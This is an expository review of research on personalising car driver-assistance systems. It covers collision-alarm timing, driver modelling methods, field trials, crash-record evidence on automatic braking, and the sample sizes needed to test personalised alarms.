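Speed affects both the chance of a crash and its severity, so slowing down usually improves safety when the driver was speeding, following too closely or still distracted. A warning that makes a distracted driver slow down further gives them more time to react, but if it makes them put the phone away, they can safely regain some of the lost speed.

An attentive driver on a clear road mostly loses time. With the average-driver assistant, Marge's high-speed return was 5.6% lower than with her own. If that reflects steady slower driving, it would add about 43 seconds to a 20 km motorway trip at 100 km/h. Her braking distance would shrink from 77 to 69 metres, which would help if something went wrong but would otherwise be hardly noticeable.

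Slowing down can be dangerous where other drivers expect the car to keep pace. If a cautious driver joins a motorway at 80 km/h, 40 metres ahead of a car doing 110, the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so the driver behind has 4.8 seconds to brake or change lane. An alert on the slip road that makes the cautious driver slow to 70 km/h cuts this to 3.6 seconds. If the cautious driver speeds up to 110 km/h instead, the gap stays at 40 metres, but that is a following distance of only 1.3 seconds, so the driver needs a larger gap as well as enough speed.

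Hoedemaeker found that people merged more efficiently with adaptive cruise control on motorways, but on rural roads they accepted smaller gaps in oncoming traffic when overtaking. Some forgot to override the system, which then braked for an oncoming vehicle while they were on the wrong side of the road. As one remedy, *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (2025) proposes a warning that accounts for how nearby vehicles interact. It avoided the most extreme braking reactions and could improve both traffic flow and safety. A personal profile wouldn't have stopped the car from braking while overtaking, because the system had misjudged the traffic situation, not the driver.

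## How a car can learn what its driver needs

A personal profile can help only when the car's assumptions about its driver are wrong. The driver can supply the profile by picking a setting. Otherwise, the car can measure a few things about the driver, sort drivers into types, train a neural network to sum up each driver in a few numbers, or try out settings and ask the driver to rate them.

| Method | Input | Output | Main failure |
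|---|---|---|---|
| Menu setting | The driver's choice | One of a few presets | Drivers misjudge what they need |
| Measured parameters | Recorded braking, steering or following | A few numbers, such as a reaction time | The numbers change with the situation |
| Driver types | A summary of past driving, sometimes with age or sex | One of about three to five types | Some drivers get the wrong type or fall between two |
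| Learned description | Clips of driving, usually with some labels | A point in a space of a few dimensions | Some traits don't show in ordinary driving |
| Optimisation with the driver | Ratings and driving scores after each trial | The settings that scored best | Ratings may reflect comfort rather than safety |

### Settings and measured numbers

Learning from the driver's behaviour avoids the main drawbacks of a menu, because it takes none of the driver's attention and can fit many parameters at once. However, Hasenjäger and colleagues warn that the car may not behave as drivers expect, and that drivers may not understand why.

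One cruise control in the survey combines the two approaches. The driver turns on a learning mode and drives by hand for a short time. The system then copies the time gaps it recorded. The driver knows when the car is learning and can avoid teaching it on an unusual drive. Its developers tested it only by replaying recorded driving, so it is unclear whether people would use the learning mode well.

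Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception*, described each driver with four numbers. They used recordings of eight people driving in a simulator at a constant 90 km/h. In each trial, an obstacle appeared up to 175 metres ahead. The simulator recorded how far the driver turned the wheel in the next second, and the driver gave a spoken number for how much steering seemed necessary.

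Chen and colleagues modelled the risk a driver perceives as the damage from an imagined crash, discounted the further away it is:

$$R = \max_{t \le T}\; k\, G_t\, e^{-At}\, e^{-Bd_t}$$

$G_t$ is the damage from a crash $t$ seconds ahead and $d_t$ is the distance between the car and the obstacle at that moment. The four personal numbers are how far ahead the driver looks ($T$), how seriously they take the damage ($k$), and how quickly their concern fades with time ($A$) and distance ($B$).

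The drivers looked an average of 4.2 seconds (105 metres) ahead judging by their steering, but nearly 6 seconds (almost 150 metres) judging by the spoken numbers. Each driver's parameters therefore depended on whether the researchers measured actions or words. Chen and colleagues also chose each driver's $T$ by inspecting the data. A straight simulated road can't show whether these estimates hold in traffic.

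### Sorting drivers into types

Sorting drivers into types needs less data than fitting parameters to each driver, because the car only has to choose between a few types. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe a stop-and-go cruise control that puts each driver in one of three groups based on how they drive, and accelerates differently for each group. Another system used three driver profiles and demographic information to predict which following gap drivers would choose and when they would switch cruise control on or off. Its developers didn't validate the predictions.

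Sorting drivers into types gives similar drivers different settings when they fall on either side of a boundary. Suppose three types have alarms at headways of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, and the first boundary is at 1.25 seconds. Two drivers who usually follow at 1.24 and 1.26 seconds are almost identical, but their alarms sound at headways half a second apart, or 18 metres at 130 km/h.

Chen and colleagues object that the usual labels, such as aggressive or conservative, describe how a driver's own car moves and ignore how the driver interacts with other road users. Some recent work on automated driving does not sort drivers into types. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) treats each driver as a separate category and records several sessions per person, which also captures how a person's style changes with the surroundings. *Drive My Way* (2026) pairs the recorded driving of thirty people with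 profiles of their backgrounds and habits. With either approach, a car needs information about a new driver before it can adapt to them.

### A learned description of the driver

DeCastro and colleagues proposed a way for a car to infer whether its driver is more like Lisa, Marge, Bart or Homer. They generated about 17 hours of simulated driving for each of the four and trained a neural network to map each driver to a point in a two-dimensional space, where drivers who behave alike are close together.

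The network works in these steps:

1. A recurrent network reads a 20-second clip of driving, one moment at a time, and keeps a running summary of what it has read.
2. The software averages the summaries of eight clips from the same driver. Eight clips make up less than three minutes of driving, but they reduce the effect of any single odd moment.
3. The averaged summary gives a probability distribution over the two-dimensional space, with a mean and a variance. A point $z$ drawn from it describes the driver.
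4. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what a driver at that point seems to want.

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual process: it starts with behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. DeCastro and colleagues trained two programs in turn. One was a simulated driver that tried to earn the rewards estimated so far. The other, the discriminator, tried to tell the simulated driver's moves from the recorded ones, using

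$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s',z)}}{e^{f(s,a,s',z)} + \pi(a \mid s,z)}$$

where $f$ is the estimated reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in situation $s'$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the simulated driver would take that action. A value near 1 means that the move looks recorded, and 0.5 means that the discriminator can't tell. As the simulated driver becomes harder to tell from the recorded one, $f$ becomes a better account of what the recorded driver seems to want. Both programs take $z$ as an input, so one pair can represent all four drivers.

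Labels add another pressure. For each pair of points at distance $\ell$, training adds a penalty of

$$\ell^2 \text{ if the labels match,} \qquad \max(0,\ \epsilon - \ell)^2 \text{ if they differ}$$

This pulls points with the same label together and pushes points with different labels at least $\epsilon$ apart.

DeCastro and colleagues compared three versions: one without labels, one with 20% of the data labelled by driver type, and one with 20% labelled by the driver's preferences about help. They measured how far each version separated drivers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Averaged over pairs of drivers, it was 435 without labels, 2,872 with preference labels and 4,940 with type labels. The researchers suggest that asking some drivers what they prefer would be easier than labelling types.

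The ranking is clear, but these numbers aren't error rates, and an average over pairs can hide an overlap within one pair. With type labels, the network separated drivers who were often distracted from attentive ones, and Bart from Homer, but it had trouble telling Lisa from Marge. DeCastro and colleagues suspect that the merge task doesn't reveal the difference between two attentive drivers.

Lisa ignores alerts and Marge acts on them, so an assistant has good reason to tell them apart. In the simulation, receptiveness to alerts affects behaviour only while an alert is in effect, so the network could infer it from driving without alerts only through the simulation's assumed link between receptiveness and caution. A car could learn about receptiveness more directly by recording what its driver does after each alert.

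### Inferring impulsivity from driving

Two years later, researchers at the same institute tried a similar network on real people. Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference*, focused on impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response. They recruited 39 people, aged either 18 to 22 or over 65, for a simulator that moves like a car, and analysed data from the 27 who remained after motion sickness and technical faults ruled out the others.

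Participants drove laps with eight traffic lights, four of which turned yellow as they approached. After a practice lap and a lap without warnings, they drove four laps with warnings, in random order. The warning was either a set of lines across the road or a yellow circle in the driver's view, and it appeared either 185 metres before the light or when the light changed. Participants also filled in questionnaires and did reaction tests.

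All four versions lowered average speed over the lap, but the effect at yellow lights depended on the driver. Less impulsive people tended to slow down when they saw a warning, and more impulsive people tended to speed up. One questionnaire scale measured how much people seek new and exciting experiences. In the fitted model for that scale, the warning slowed drivers who scored below about 12.4 and sped up those who scored above it, so the effect changed direction close to the average score of 11.7. Sumner and colleagues tested many traits on only 27 people, so some of the weaker links could be due to chance.

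The network learned to infer four of these measures from recent driving, and a second program used its estimates to decide whether to show a warning. For each person, the researchers trained the software on the other 26 drivers and checked its decisions against laps the person had already driven. The table gives the average speed while the light was yellow.

| Rule | Speed |
|---|---|
| Never show a warning | 62.5 km/h |
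| Show it at random | 56.5 km/h |
| Always show a warning | 55.7 km/h |
| Show it according to the inferred traits | 54.4 km/h |

Always showing the warning achieved more than four fifths of the personalised rule's speed reduction. The remaining difference of about 1.4 km/h is well within the margin of error, since each average has a standard error of around 4 km/h. The personalised rule made the better choice 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody drove with the system making live decisions. A lower speed at a yellow light is also only a rough sign of safety, because a driver too close to stop may be safer continuing.

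The finding that a warning can make some drivers speed up matters more than the small gain from personalising warnings. It resembles the American experiment in which warnings made calm drivers more aggressive, and it means a car could do harm by assigning a driver the wrong type.

Everyday driving may also reveal some mental abilities. In *Estimating Driver Personality Traits from On-Road Driving Data*, Kimura, Yoshihara and colleagues (2023) used pedal, steering and motion data from 23 older drivers on public roads to estimate their scores on cognitive tests. The estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on a test of joining numbers and letters in order, and 0.71 with scores on a test of how quickly people take in their surroundings without moving their eyes. These were the best results from many combinations of model and road type. The 0.71 came from intersections, while data from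 main roads gave correlations close to zero or slightly negative for the same test. Everyone drove the same route, and Kimura and colleagues say their method can't be used when drivers take different routes.

### Trying settings out on the driver

Li and colleagues used *BlurDriving*, the virtual-reality display that blurred parts of the scene, for a direct test of tuning an aid to each person. Their software varied six settings: how far ahead the blur extended, and how strongly it affected buildings, vehicles, advertisements, roadside objects and pedestrians.

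Each person made 19 short drives past four sets of traffic lights, with different settings each time. After each drive, they rated how safe they felt and how demanding the drive was. The software also scored how smoothly they drove, and set the score to zero if they ran a red light, hit something or drove faster than 50 km/h for more than five seconds.

The first 13 drives used the same spread of settings for everyone. For the last six, the software chose settings by Bayesian optimisation, as the parking assistant in *ProVoice* did. With three goals, there may be no single best setting, because a setting that feels safer may lead to rougher driving. The software therefore kept each setting unless another did at least as well on all three goals and better on at least one. From these settings, called the Pareto front, Li and colleagues chose the one with the highest combined score as the person's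 profile.

The settings on the Pareto front differed widely from person to person. In the first experiment, 23 people then drove through light traffic with their own profile and with no blur, and no measure differed significantly between the two conditions. Ten preferred driving with the blur and 13 preferred driving without it.

The second experiment, with 24 people, had up to twice as many vehicles and a memory task on some drives. It also included a fixed blur, which softened buildings, advertisements and roadside objects but kept vehicles and pedestrians sharp. The memory task made people feel less safe and raised their workload. Neither the personal nor the fixed blur reliably changed those ratings, and neither significantly affected collisions, red-light violations, speeding or the path people drove. Seventeen people preferred no blur, and the other seven chose the personal version.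 Some people felt dizzy, and some paid more attention to the blurred objects because they tried to identify them.

The wide range of best settings is not strong evidence for personalisation, because people tried each setting only once and random variation in ratings and driving would also have produced different "best" settings. Li and colleagues caution that the variety doesn't show that personalisation improves driving. They also found that people's sense of safety was closely linked to how demanding the drive felt, but not to the driving score. Software that tunes a display to feel safe may mostly be tuning it for comfort.

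The null result may also be due more to blur than to tuning. No choice of settings can make an unhelpful aid useful, and the experiments included no sudden hazards, where fewer distractions might have helped. Collision alarms do help distracted drivers, so tuning their timing could still be worthwhile. Tuning them by trial and rating would be much harder, though, because drivers rarely need the alarm.

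### New drivers and shared cars

A car knows nothing about a new driver. The usual remedy is to start from the average and move towards the individual as data come in, as the reaction-time model by Rakhshan and colleagues does. In its simplest form, the estimate after $n$ observations is

$$\hat r = \frac{n\,\bar x + k\,m}{n + k}$$

where $\bar x$ is the driver's own average, $m$ is the average over all drivers, and $k$ is the variance within one driver divided by the variance between drivers. Suppose the average driver reacts in 1.2 seconds, $k$ is 4 and a new driver's first four reactions average 0.8 seconds. The car then assumes 1.0 seconds. If the driver's average stays the same, the car assumes 0.84 seconds after 36 reactions. A driver who varies a lot has a larger $k$, so the car takes longer to move away from the average.

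A few minutes of driving can be enough to recognise a person. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *DriveDNA*, collected 975 hours of ordinary driving by 465 people in 115 models of car. After five minutes with a driver it had never seen, their best network scored 0.935 at recognising that person on other drives, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they compared only stretches with the same car model, type of driving and speed range, the score fell to 0.811. The score for simple statistics, such as average speed and braking, fell from 0.707 to 0.550, which is close to guessing. Much of what looks like personal style therefore comes from the car or the road.

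Wang and colleagues found that recognising drivers did not help much in predicting what they would do. Giving the software data on a driver's earlier driving reduced the error in predicting acceleration and steering over the next five seconds by about 0.8%. The network that was best at recognising people did not improve the predictions at all. The researchers didn't test warnings, so personal data might be more useful for timing an alarm than for predicting motion.

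Drivers are harder to tell apart in a shared car. Two people in one household drive it on many of the same roads, so the matched score of 0.811 is a better guide than 0.935. A score of 0.811 means that if the network compares two drives by one person and two drives by different people, it rates the wrong pair as more alike about 19% of the time. Video from the windscreen scored 0.937, about the same as motion data, but only 0.675 under matched conditions, probably because the network had learned to recognise places. Such a system might mistake anyone who does the school run for Ana.

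If the car doesn't detect a change of driver, it will mix two people's data. DeCastro's network averages eight clips on the assumption that they come from one person, so a mixture of Marge's and Bart's clips could produce a point that describes neither driver. Drivers can avoid this by using a personal key or choosing their name from a menu, without the biometric identification that European rules forbid for distraction warnings. If it is unclear who is driving, the car can return to the standard settings.

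### Drivers who change and drivers the car gets wrong

Drivers change as they gain experience, grow older or recover from an illness. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe a prototype that keeps learning whenever the driver follows another car manually, and gives more weight to recent driving. It adopts new parameters only once they have settled and passed a plausibility check. If each trip counts for 2% less than the one after it, a trip loses half its weight after about 34 more trips, or 17 days of commuting.

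A car with a shorter memory adapts to changes in the driver faster, but its estimates are noisier, and a very short memory tracks the driver's mood rather than their habits. There is little evidence about how quickly the relevant traits change. In *Influence of Driving Experience on Visual Search*, experienced drivers were quicker to stop a response they had begun, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Showing that experience caused such a difference would require following the same people over time.

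The cost of assigning the wrong type depends on the direction of the mistake. Suppose half of all drivers react like Ana, in 0.7 seconds, and half like Ben, in 2.0 seconds. As before, each tenth of a second of unnecessary warning costs 1 point and a crash costs 100. If the car mistakes Ana for Ben, the alarm comes 1.3 seconds too early, which costs 13 points. If it mistakes Ben for Ana, he crashes. With an error rate of $e$ for both types, the average cost is

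$$\tfrac{1}{2}(13e + 100e) = 56.5e$$

Giving everyone Ben's alarm loses 6.5 points on average. Sorting drivers is better only if the car gets fewer than about one in nine wrong. For an individual driver, the car should therefore use the late alarm only when it is nearly 90% sure that the driver is quick. Sumner and colleagues' software made the better choice 56% of the time. It was deciding something different, but its result suggests that a car would often have to keep using the cautious alarm.

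### Learning from a tailgater

A car that copies its driver also copies bad habits. If the driver tailgates, for example, the car would learn to warn later. Drivers may also misjudge their own style. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe a simulator study in which people preferred an automated driving style that they believed was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively.

Bounded personalisation limits what the car can learn. In *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) give a detailed steering example. Two people each drove 16 combinations of speed and left-hand curve in a simulator, and the software inferred how far each driver moved towards the inside of the curve and how far ahead they aimed. At 70 km/h, one driver aimed about 21 metres ahead and the other about 10.

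Kim and colleagues protected the lane edges in two ways. They excluded any recorded drive that broke fixed safety limits, and they made settings less probable if they would bring the car within 25 cm of the edge of the lane. For a smallest clearance of $c$ metres on one curve, the software multiplies a setting's probability by

$$\exp\left(-225\left[\frac{0.25 - c}{0.25}\right]_+^2\right)$$

where the plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. A clearance of 24 cm multiplies the probability by about 0.7, and a clearance of 20 cm by about 0.0001.

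Without this penalty, the first driver's controller came within 22 cm of the edge on two of the 16 curves. Adding it raised the smallest clearances on those curves to 27 and 28 cm, and changed the controller's average distance from the driver's own path by less than 1 cm on any curve. The penalty had most effect where the recordings left the driver's habits uncertain, and there it moved the controller towards the safer part of the range that fitted the driver. When the controllers steered a real steering wheel connected to a simulated car, they kept more than 25 cm from the edge for both drivers and followed the drivers' paths on new curves more closely than a baseline controller did.

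The computation took 30 hours per driver to reach a nearly final answer, and the test included only two people driving left-hand bends. The same method could apply to following distance, with a penalty for short headways instead of small clearances. If every recording of a tailgater broke the limit, the car would have nothing to learn from and would keep the standard alarm.

The other remedies also separate what the car learns from what it may do. One controller in Hasenjäger's survey predicts the acceleration a driver would choose, then computes the nearest sequence that respects fixed limits. Li and colleagues suggest using trials to find a person's default blur and acceptable range, then reducing the blur or turning it off when risk rises. Limits can be too loose, however. During their tuning, everything within 30 metres stayed sharp, but a driver at 50 km/h who reacts in 1.2 seconds and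 brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 36 metres to stop. The fixed blur in their second experiment kept the nearest 40 metres sharp.

A penalty is also weaker than a fixed limit, because enough recordings of a driver who always stays just inside the safety limits could outweigh it. Panou's collision alarm avoided this with a fixed minimum of 0.7 seconds.

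## Evidence from cars on real roads

Limits on what a car may learn, such as the floor under Panou's alarm, help only if drivers keep the system on through months of ordinary driving. Field tests can check this, unlike simulator sessions, because researchers lend people a car to use as their own and record what happens. These tests are usually too small to include crashes. Crash records cover millions of cars but contain little information about the drivers.

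### A month with a collision alarm

The field trial in which drivers found many collision alerts unhelpful ran from March 2003 to November 2004. General Motors and the University of Michigan lent ten Buick LeSabres to 96 participants in turn. NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Report* (2005) concentrates on the 66 who had the final version of the system. Half were women, and participants were in their 20s, 40s and 60s. Each kept the car for four weeks. It worked like an ordinary LeSabre for the first week and had a collision alarm and adaptive cruise control for the other three.

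The alarm was an average-driver design, since nobody could change its timing or switch it off. Drivers could adjust only a milder warning that came before it, a picture of a car on the windscreen that grew as the danger increased.

The alarm sounded about once every 150 km on average, but drivers' rates ranged from once every 2,000 km to once every 37 km. Differences between drivers affected the results more than any other factor. Some of those differences came from their routes, because alarms were six times as frequent on ordinary roads as on freeways.

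When people drove without cruise control, 36% of alarms came from objects that had never been in the car's path, such as signs and mailboxes. Another 32% came from vehicles that shared the driver's lane for only part of the approach, often because they were turning off. Only 27% came from a moving vehicle that stayed in the lane throughout. Adjusting alarms to each driver's reaction time could improve the timing of only that last group. Acceptance was not significantly related to how many alarms a driver heard, so reducing the number of alarms may not be enough to increase acceptance.

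Najm, Stearns and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of an Automotive Rear-End Collision Avoidance System*, assessed the same test for the US government. They judged that only 28 alarms, about 3% of the total, had warned of a possible crash. In another 3% or so, the driver's eyes had been off the road for at least 1.5 seconds before the alarm. Silencing the alarm for drivers watching the road would therefore have removed nearly all alarms, including any true warnings given to those drivers.

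About 41% of drivers said they would have switched the alarm off if they could, more than the one third that Jamson and colleagues cited from a US trial. But 45% said they would probably or definitely buy it, and most thought it would help other people more than themselves. What drivers said after three weeks may differ from what they would do.

The cruise control was more popular, and it offered six following gaps from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds. The shortest and longest were almost equally popular, the shortest mostly with younger drivers and the longest mostly with older ones. A single gap of 1.5 seconds would have suited neither group. Drivers typically changed the gap only two or three times in three weeks, so a menu seems to have worked well for this setting.

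Drivers were less settled about the sensitivity of the windscreen warning picture, which the typical driver changed about 30 times and one driver changed 92 times. Some of this was experimenting, because drivers made more than twice as many changes in their first week with the system as in later weeks. Still, a car that learned from these choices would have found that drivers' preferred warning sensitivity kept changing, while their preferred gap stayed steady.

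### Longer gaps in Michigan, shorter ones in Shanghai

The Michigan drivers kept slightly longer gaps when they had the alarm. In the first week, they spent 30% of their following time less than a second behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 25.5% in the assisted weeks. The improvement came on freeways and in daylight.

Zhu, Wang and Hu, in *Impact on car following behavior of a forward collision warning system*, found the opposite in Shanghai. Between 2012 and 2015, 60 commuters each drove one of five cars for two months, covering 161,055 km in total. The system was on only in the second month. It beeped when the time to collision fell to 2.7 seconds, chimed when the headway fell to 0.6 seconds, and displayed the headway as a number. In 3,000 randomly chosen periods of car following, the average headway was 0.24 seconds shorter with the system on, which is about 7 metres at 100 km/h. The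 share of time at short headways did not change.

Zhu and colleagues also list earlier road studies, including one in Israel by Shinar and Schechtman and a later one in the US by LeBlanc and colleagues.

| Road study, cars only | When the system warned about the gap | Average headway | Time at short headways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinar and Schechtman | Red light below 1.2 s, with a sound below 0.8 s | Longer | Less |
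| Michigan | Growing picture, at a threshold the driver chose | Longer on freeways and by day | Less |
| LeBlanc and colleagues | Sound and light below 2.5 s | Shorter | More |
| Shanghai | Chime and red icon at 0.6 s | Shorter | No change |

The threshold may explain part of the difference. The Shanghai display showed a green car at any headway between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds, so a driver following dangerously close, at 0.7 seconds, saw green. But drivers also followed more closely with LeBlanc's system, which warned much earlier. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Shanghai system made drivers more alert to changes in the gap, which let them follow more closely and could improve traffic flow without reducing safety. They measured headways and reactions, but not crashes.

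In both Michigan and Shanghai, everybody drove without the system first and then with it, so some of the change could come from getting used to a borrowed car or from the time of year. A better design would give half the drivers the system first.

The two teams that analysed the Michigan data also disagree about whether the system reduced danger. The Michigan researchers studied driving without cruise control and found that the alarm did not change how often drivers got into conflicts with the vehicle ahead or how serious the conflicts were. Najm and colleagues counted all driving, with and without cruise control, but left out the first half of the distance driven with the system because drivers were still experimenting with it. They found 8% to 23% fewer conflicts in conditions such as daylight, moderate traffic and freeway driving.

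Cruise control was on for 37% of the assisted distance, so much of this improvement may have come from the car keeping its own gap rather than from drivers responding to the alarm. From these figures, Najm and colleagues projected that the two functions together could prevent about 10% of rear-end crashes, with a range of 3% to 17%.

### What fixed designs achieve in crash records

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes PARTS, in which US regulators and carmakers pool data on cars' equipment and link it to police crash reports. Automatic braking was associated with 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and 55% fewer such crashes with moderate or worse injuries. A separate analysis accounted for each car's mileage, in case people who buy well-equipped cars drive less, and found a 50% reduction,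 close to the 48% from the usual method.

The systems are also improving. MITRE (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership, reports a 46% reduction in crashes for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and a 52% reduction for those from 2021 to 2023. For every 100 crashes that would happen without the system, 54 remained with the older cars and 48 with the newer ones, a drop of about a ninth. The likely cause is better sensors and software. Any benefit from fitting the braking to its driver would have to be in addition to this improvement.

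These figures cover every car with the equipment, including those whose drivers switched it off, so they already reflect any benefit lost because drivers found it irritating. If one driver in ten had it off, a 49% reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 54% among those who kept it on.

Almost every new car in the US now has automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have met a pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The pledge sets a low standard, since a car can qualify by slowing by 10 mph (16 km/h) in a single low-speed test, although many current models do far better. A stricter federal rule is due to apply from 2029, but NHTSA announced in late November 2026 that it wanted to delay this to 2031.

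### Does it matter whether the car or the driver acts?

A fixed design might work best where the car acts by itself, because the driver's reaction time then matters less, and worst where the driver has to respond. The 49% for automatic braking and the 10% projected for the Michigan system fit this, but only the 49% comes from actual crashes, and sensors improved for about two decades between the Michigan cars and the newest ones. All the cars with automatic braking in the latest PARTS study also had a collision warning, so we can't tell from the records how many crashes drivers avoided by braking after the alarm.

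Other systems fit the expectation less well. MITRE reports that automatic braking for pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with them by only 9%, even though the car also does the braking in these systems. A person stepping off a kerb is probably harder to detect in time than the back of a car, and knowing more about the driver would not make detection easier.

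Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports similar findings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Front crash prevention halves front-to-rear crashes, and lane departure and blind-spot warnings also help, although they depend on the driver's response. But the institute's Jessica Jermakian says the data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control or lane centring, in which the car does most of the driving and the driver supervises. Drivers are also more likely to do other things while using them.

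In the Michigan test, by contrast, drivers did no more side tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving by hand. Those drivers had the system for only three weeks and still had to steer. Owners who have used cruise control and lane centring for years may have learned to rely on them more. A fixed design therefore seems to work best when the car intervenes briefly in an emergency it can recognise, and the driver has no reason to change how they drive beforehand.

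Automatic braking may not serve all drivers equally well. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 rear-end crashes and found that cars with automatic braking appeared more often than expected in crashes involving older drivers, on curved roads and on wintry surfaces. Cars with lane assistance also appeared more often than expected in crashes where drivers aged 65 and over ran off the road.

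Older drivers may need earlier braking than the standard system gives, which would be an argument for adapting it. But PARTS recorded only which cars had the equipment, not whether it was on or working. Older drivers may also have more of the kinds of crashes that the system handles badly, whoever is driving. In Michigan, drivers in their 60s liked the collision alarm most and chose the most sensitive settings, so reluctance to accept help is an unlikely explanation.

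### Seventeen commuters and 3,335 corrections

How often drivers correct a system shows how well a fixed design suits them. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent two Porsches to company employees, who each commuted in one for a week. The cars' cruise control also used maps and cameras to follow speed limits and slow down for bends. Whenever drivers intervened, they recorded a voice note explaining why. Of the 26 participants, 17 provided usable data, covering 4,334 km.

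They made 3,335 corrections, or one every 1.7 minutes. The table gives the main reasons, with each driver counting equally.

| Reason for the correction | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted a different speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Wanted a different speed for a bend, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Wanted to speed up or slow down at a different point for a new limit | 10.0% |
| Traffic that the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights | 27.7% |
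| Wrong data from the map, camera or radar | 12.3% |
| Everything else | About 10% |

Personal preference, including smaller preferences, accounted for 53.7% of corrections. Drivers who corrected the system more often were less satisfied with it (satisfaction and corrections per minute had a correlation of −0.60), but corrections for traffic the system was not meant to handle had no significant effect on satisfaction. All 17 drivers said they would be happier if they had to intervene less.

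Some habits belonged to only a few drivers. Six of the 17 drivers made more than 80% of the corrections to slow down later for a lower speed limit. On average, they made this correction at least seven times as often as the other 11. An assistant that slowed down later for everybody would therefore suit the six and annoy most of the rest. Some of this difference could come from their routes, though, because a driver whose commute has few speed limit changes has few chances to make this correction.

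These results are the best road evidence here that one setting can't please everyone, but they concern comfort, and the drivers often wanted to go faster. About 85% of the corrections on straight roads, or roughly a fifth of all corrections, took the car above the speed limit. Like the British drivers who overrode their speed limiters, these drivers were rejecting the speed limit itself, so a car that learned from their corrections would learn to speed.

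Corrections to following distance were rare, at about 1%. Drivers could already choose a gap from a menu, and Schwager and colleagues did not count changes to that setting. The Michigan drivers also chose a gap and mostly kept it. Together, these findings suggest that learned following distances would save drivers little effort. Learning how early to slow down, or how fast to take a roundabout, would remove more corrections, provided the car does not learn speeds above the limit.

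### How many drivers a fair comparison needs

None of these studies compared crash counts between drivers with a personal alarm and drivers with one set for the average driver. Such a trial would have to be large, because few cars cause a rear-end crash in any one year. Najm and colleagues estimated that there were about 1.8 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the US in 2002. The country then had roughly 220 million cars and light trucks, so about one in 120 ran into the vehicle ahead that year.

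Let $\lambda_1$ be the yearly crash rate per driver with the average alarm and $\lambda_2$ the rate with the personal one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a one-year trial needs this many drivers in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of drivers needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator. The last column assumes that automatic braking halves the crash rate with either alarm.

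| Crashes that the personal alarm prevents, compared with the average one | Drivers per group, alarm only | Drivers per group, alarm and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43,000 | 86,000 |
| 10% | 182,000 | 365,000 |
| 2% | 4.7 million | 9.5 million |

The lower rows are more realistic. If an alarm and adaptive cruise control together prevent about 10% of rear-end crashes, better timing of the alarm alone would probably add only a few percentage points. As automatic braking becomes standard, there will also be fewer crashes left for a better alarm to prevent, so the trial will have to be larger.

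Researchers can measure alarms, headways or near-crashes instead, which takes far fewer people. Having each person drive with both versions also helps, because people differ so much. But measures closer to real danger are still hard to collect. Najm and colleagues found that the Michigan alarm warned of a real threat about 1.8 times per 10,000 km. The Volpe Center, the government research centre where Najm worked, evaluated the state-adaptive SAVE-IT system on public roads with 12 drivers, who together covered 2,000 miles (about 3,200 km). At the Michigan rate, they would have met fewer than one real threat.

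Carmakers could get a large enough sample without a conventional trial. A manufacturer could fit a personalised alarm to a random half of the cars of one popular model, fit the standard alarm to the rest, and compare police-reported crashes over several years. The latest PARTS study drew on equipment records for 98 million vehicles, so a comparison on this scale is feasible. But the records would also need to include which alarm setting was active when the car crashed and whether the driver had switched the alarm off.
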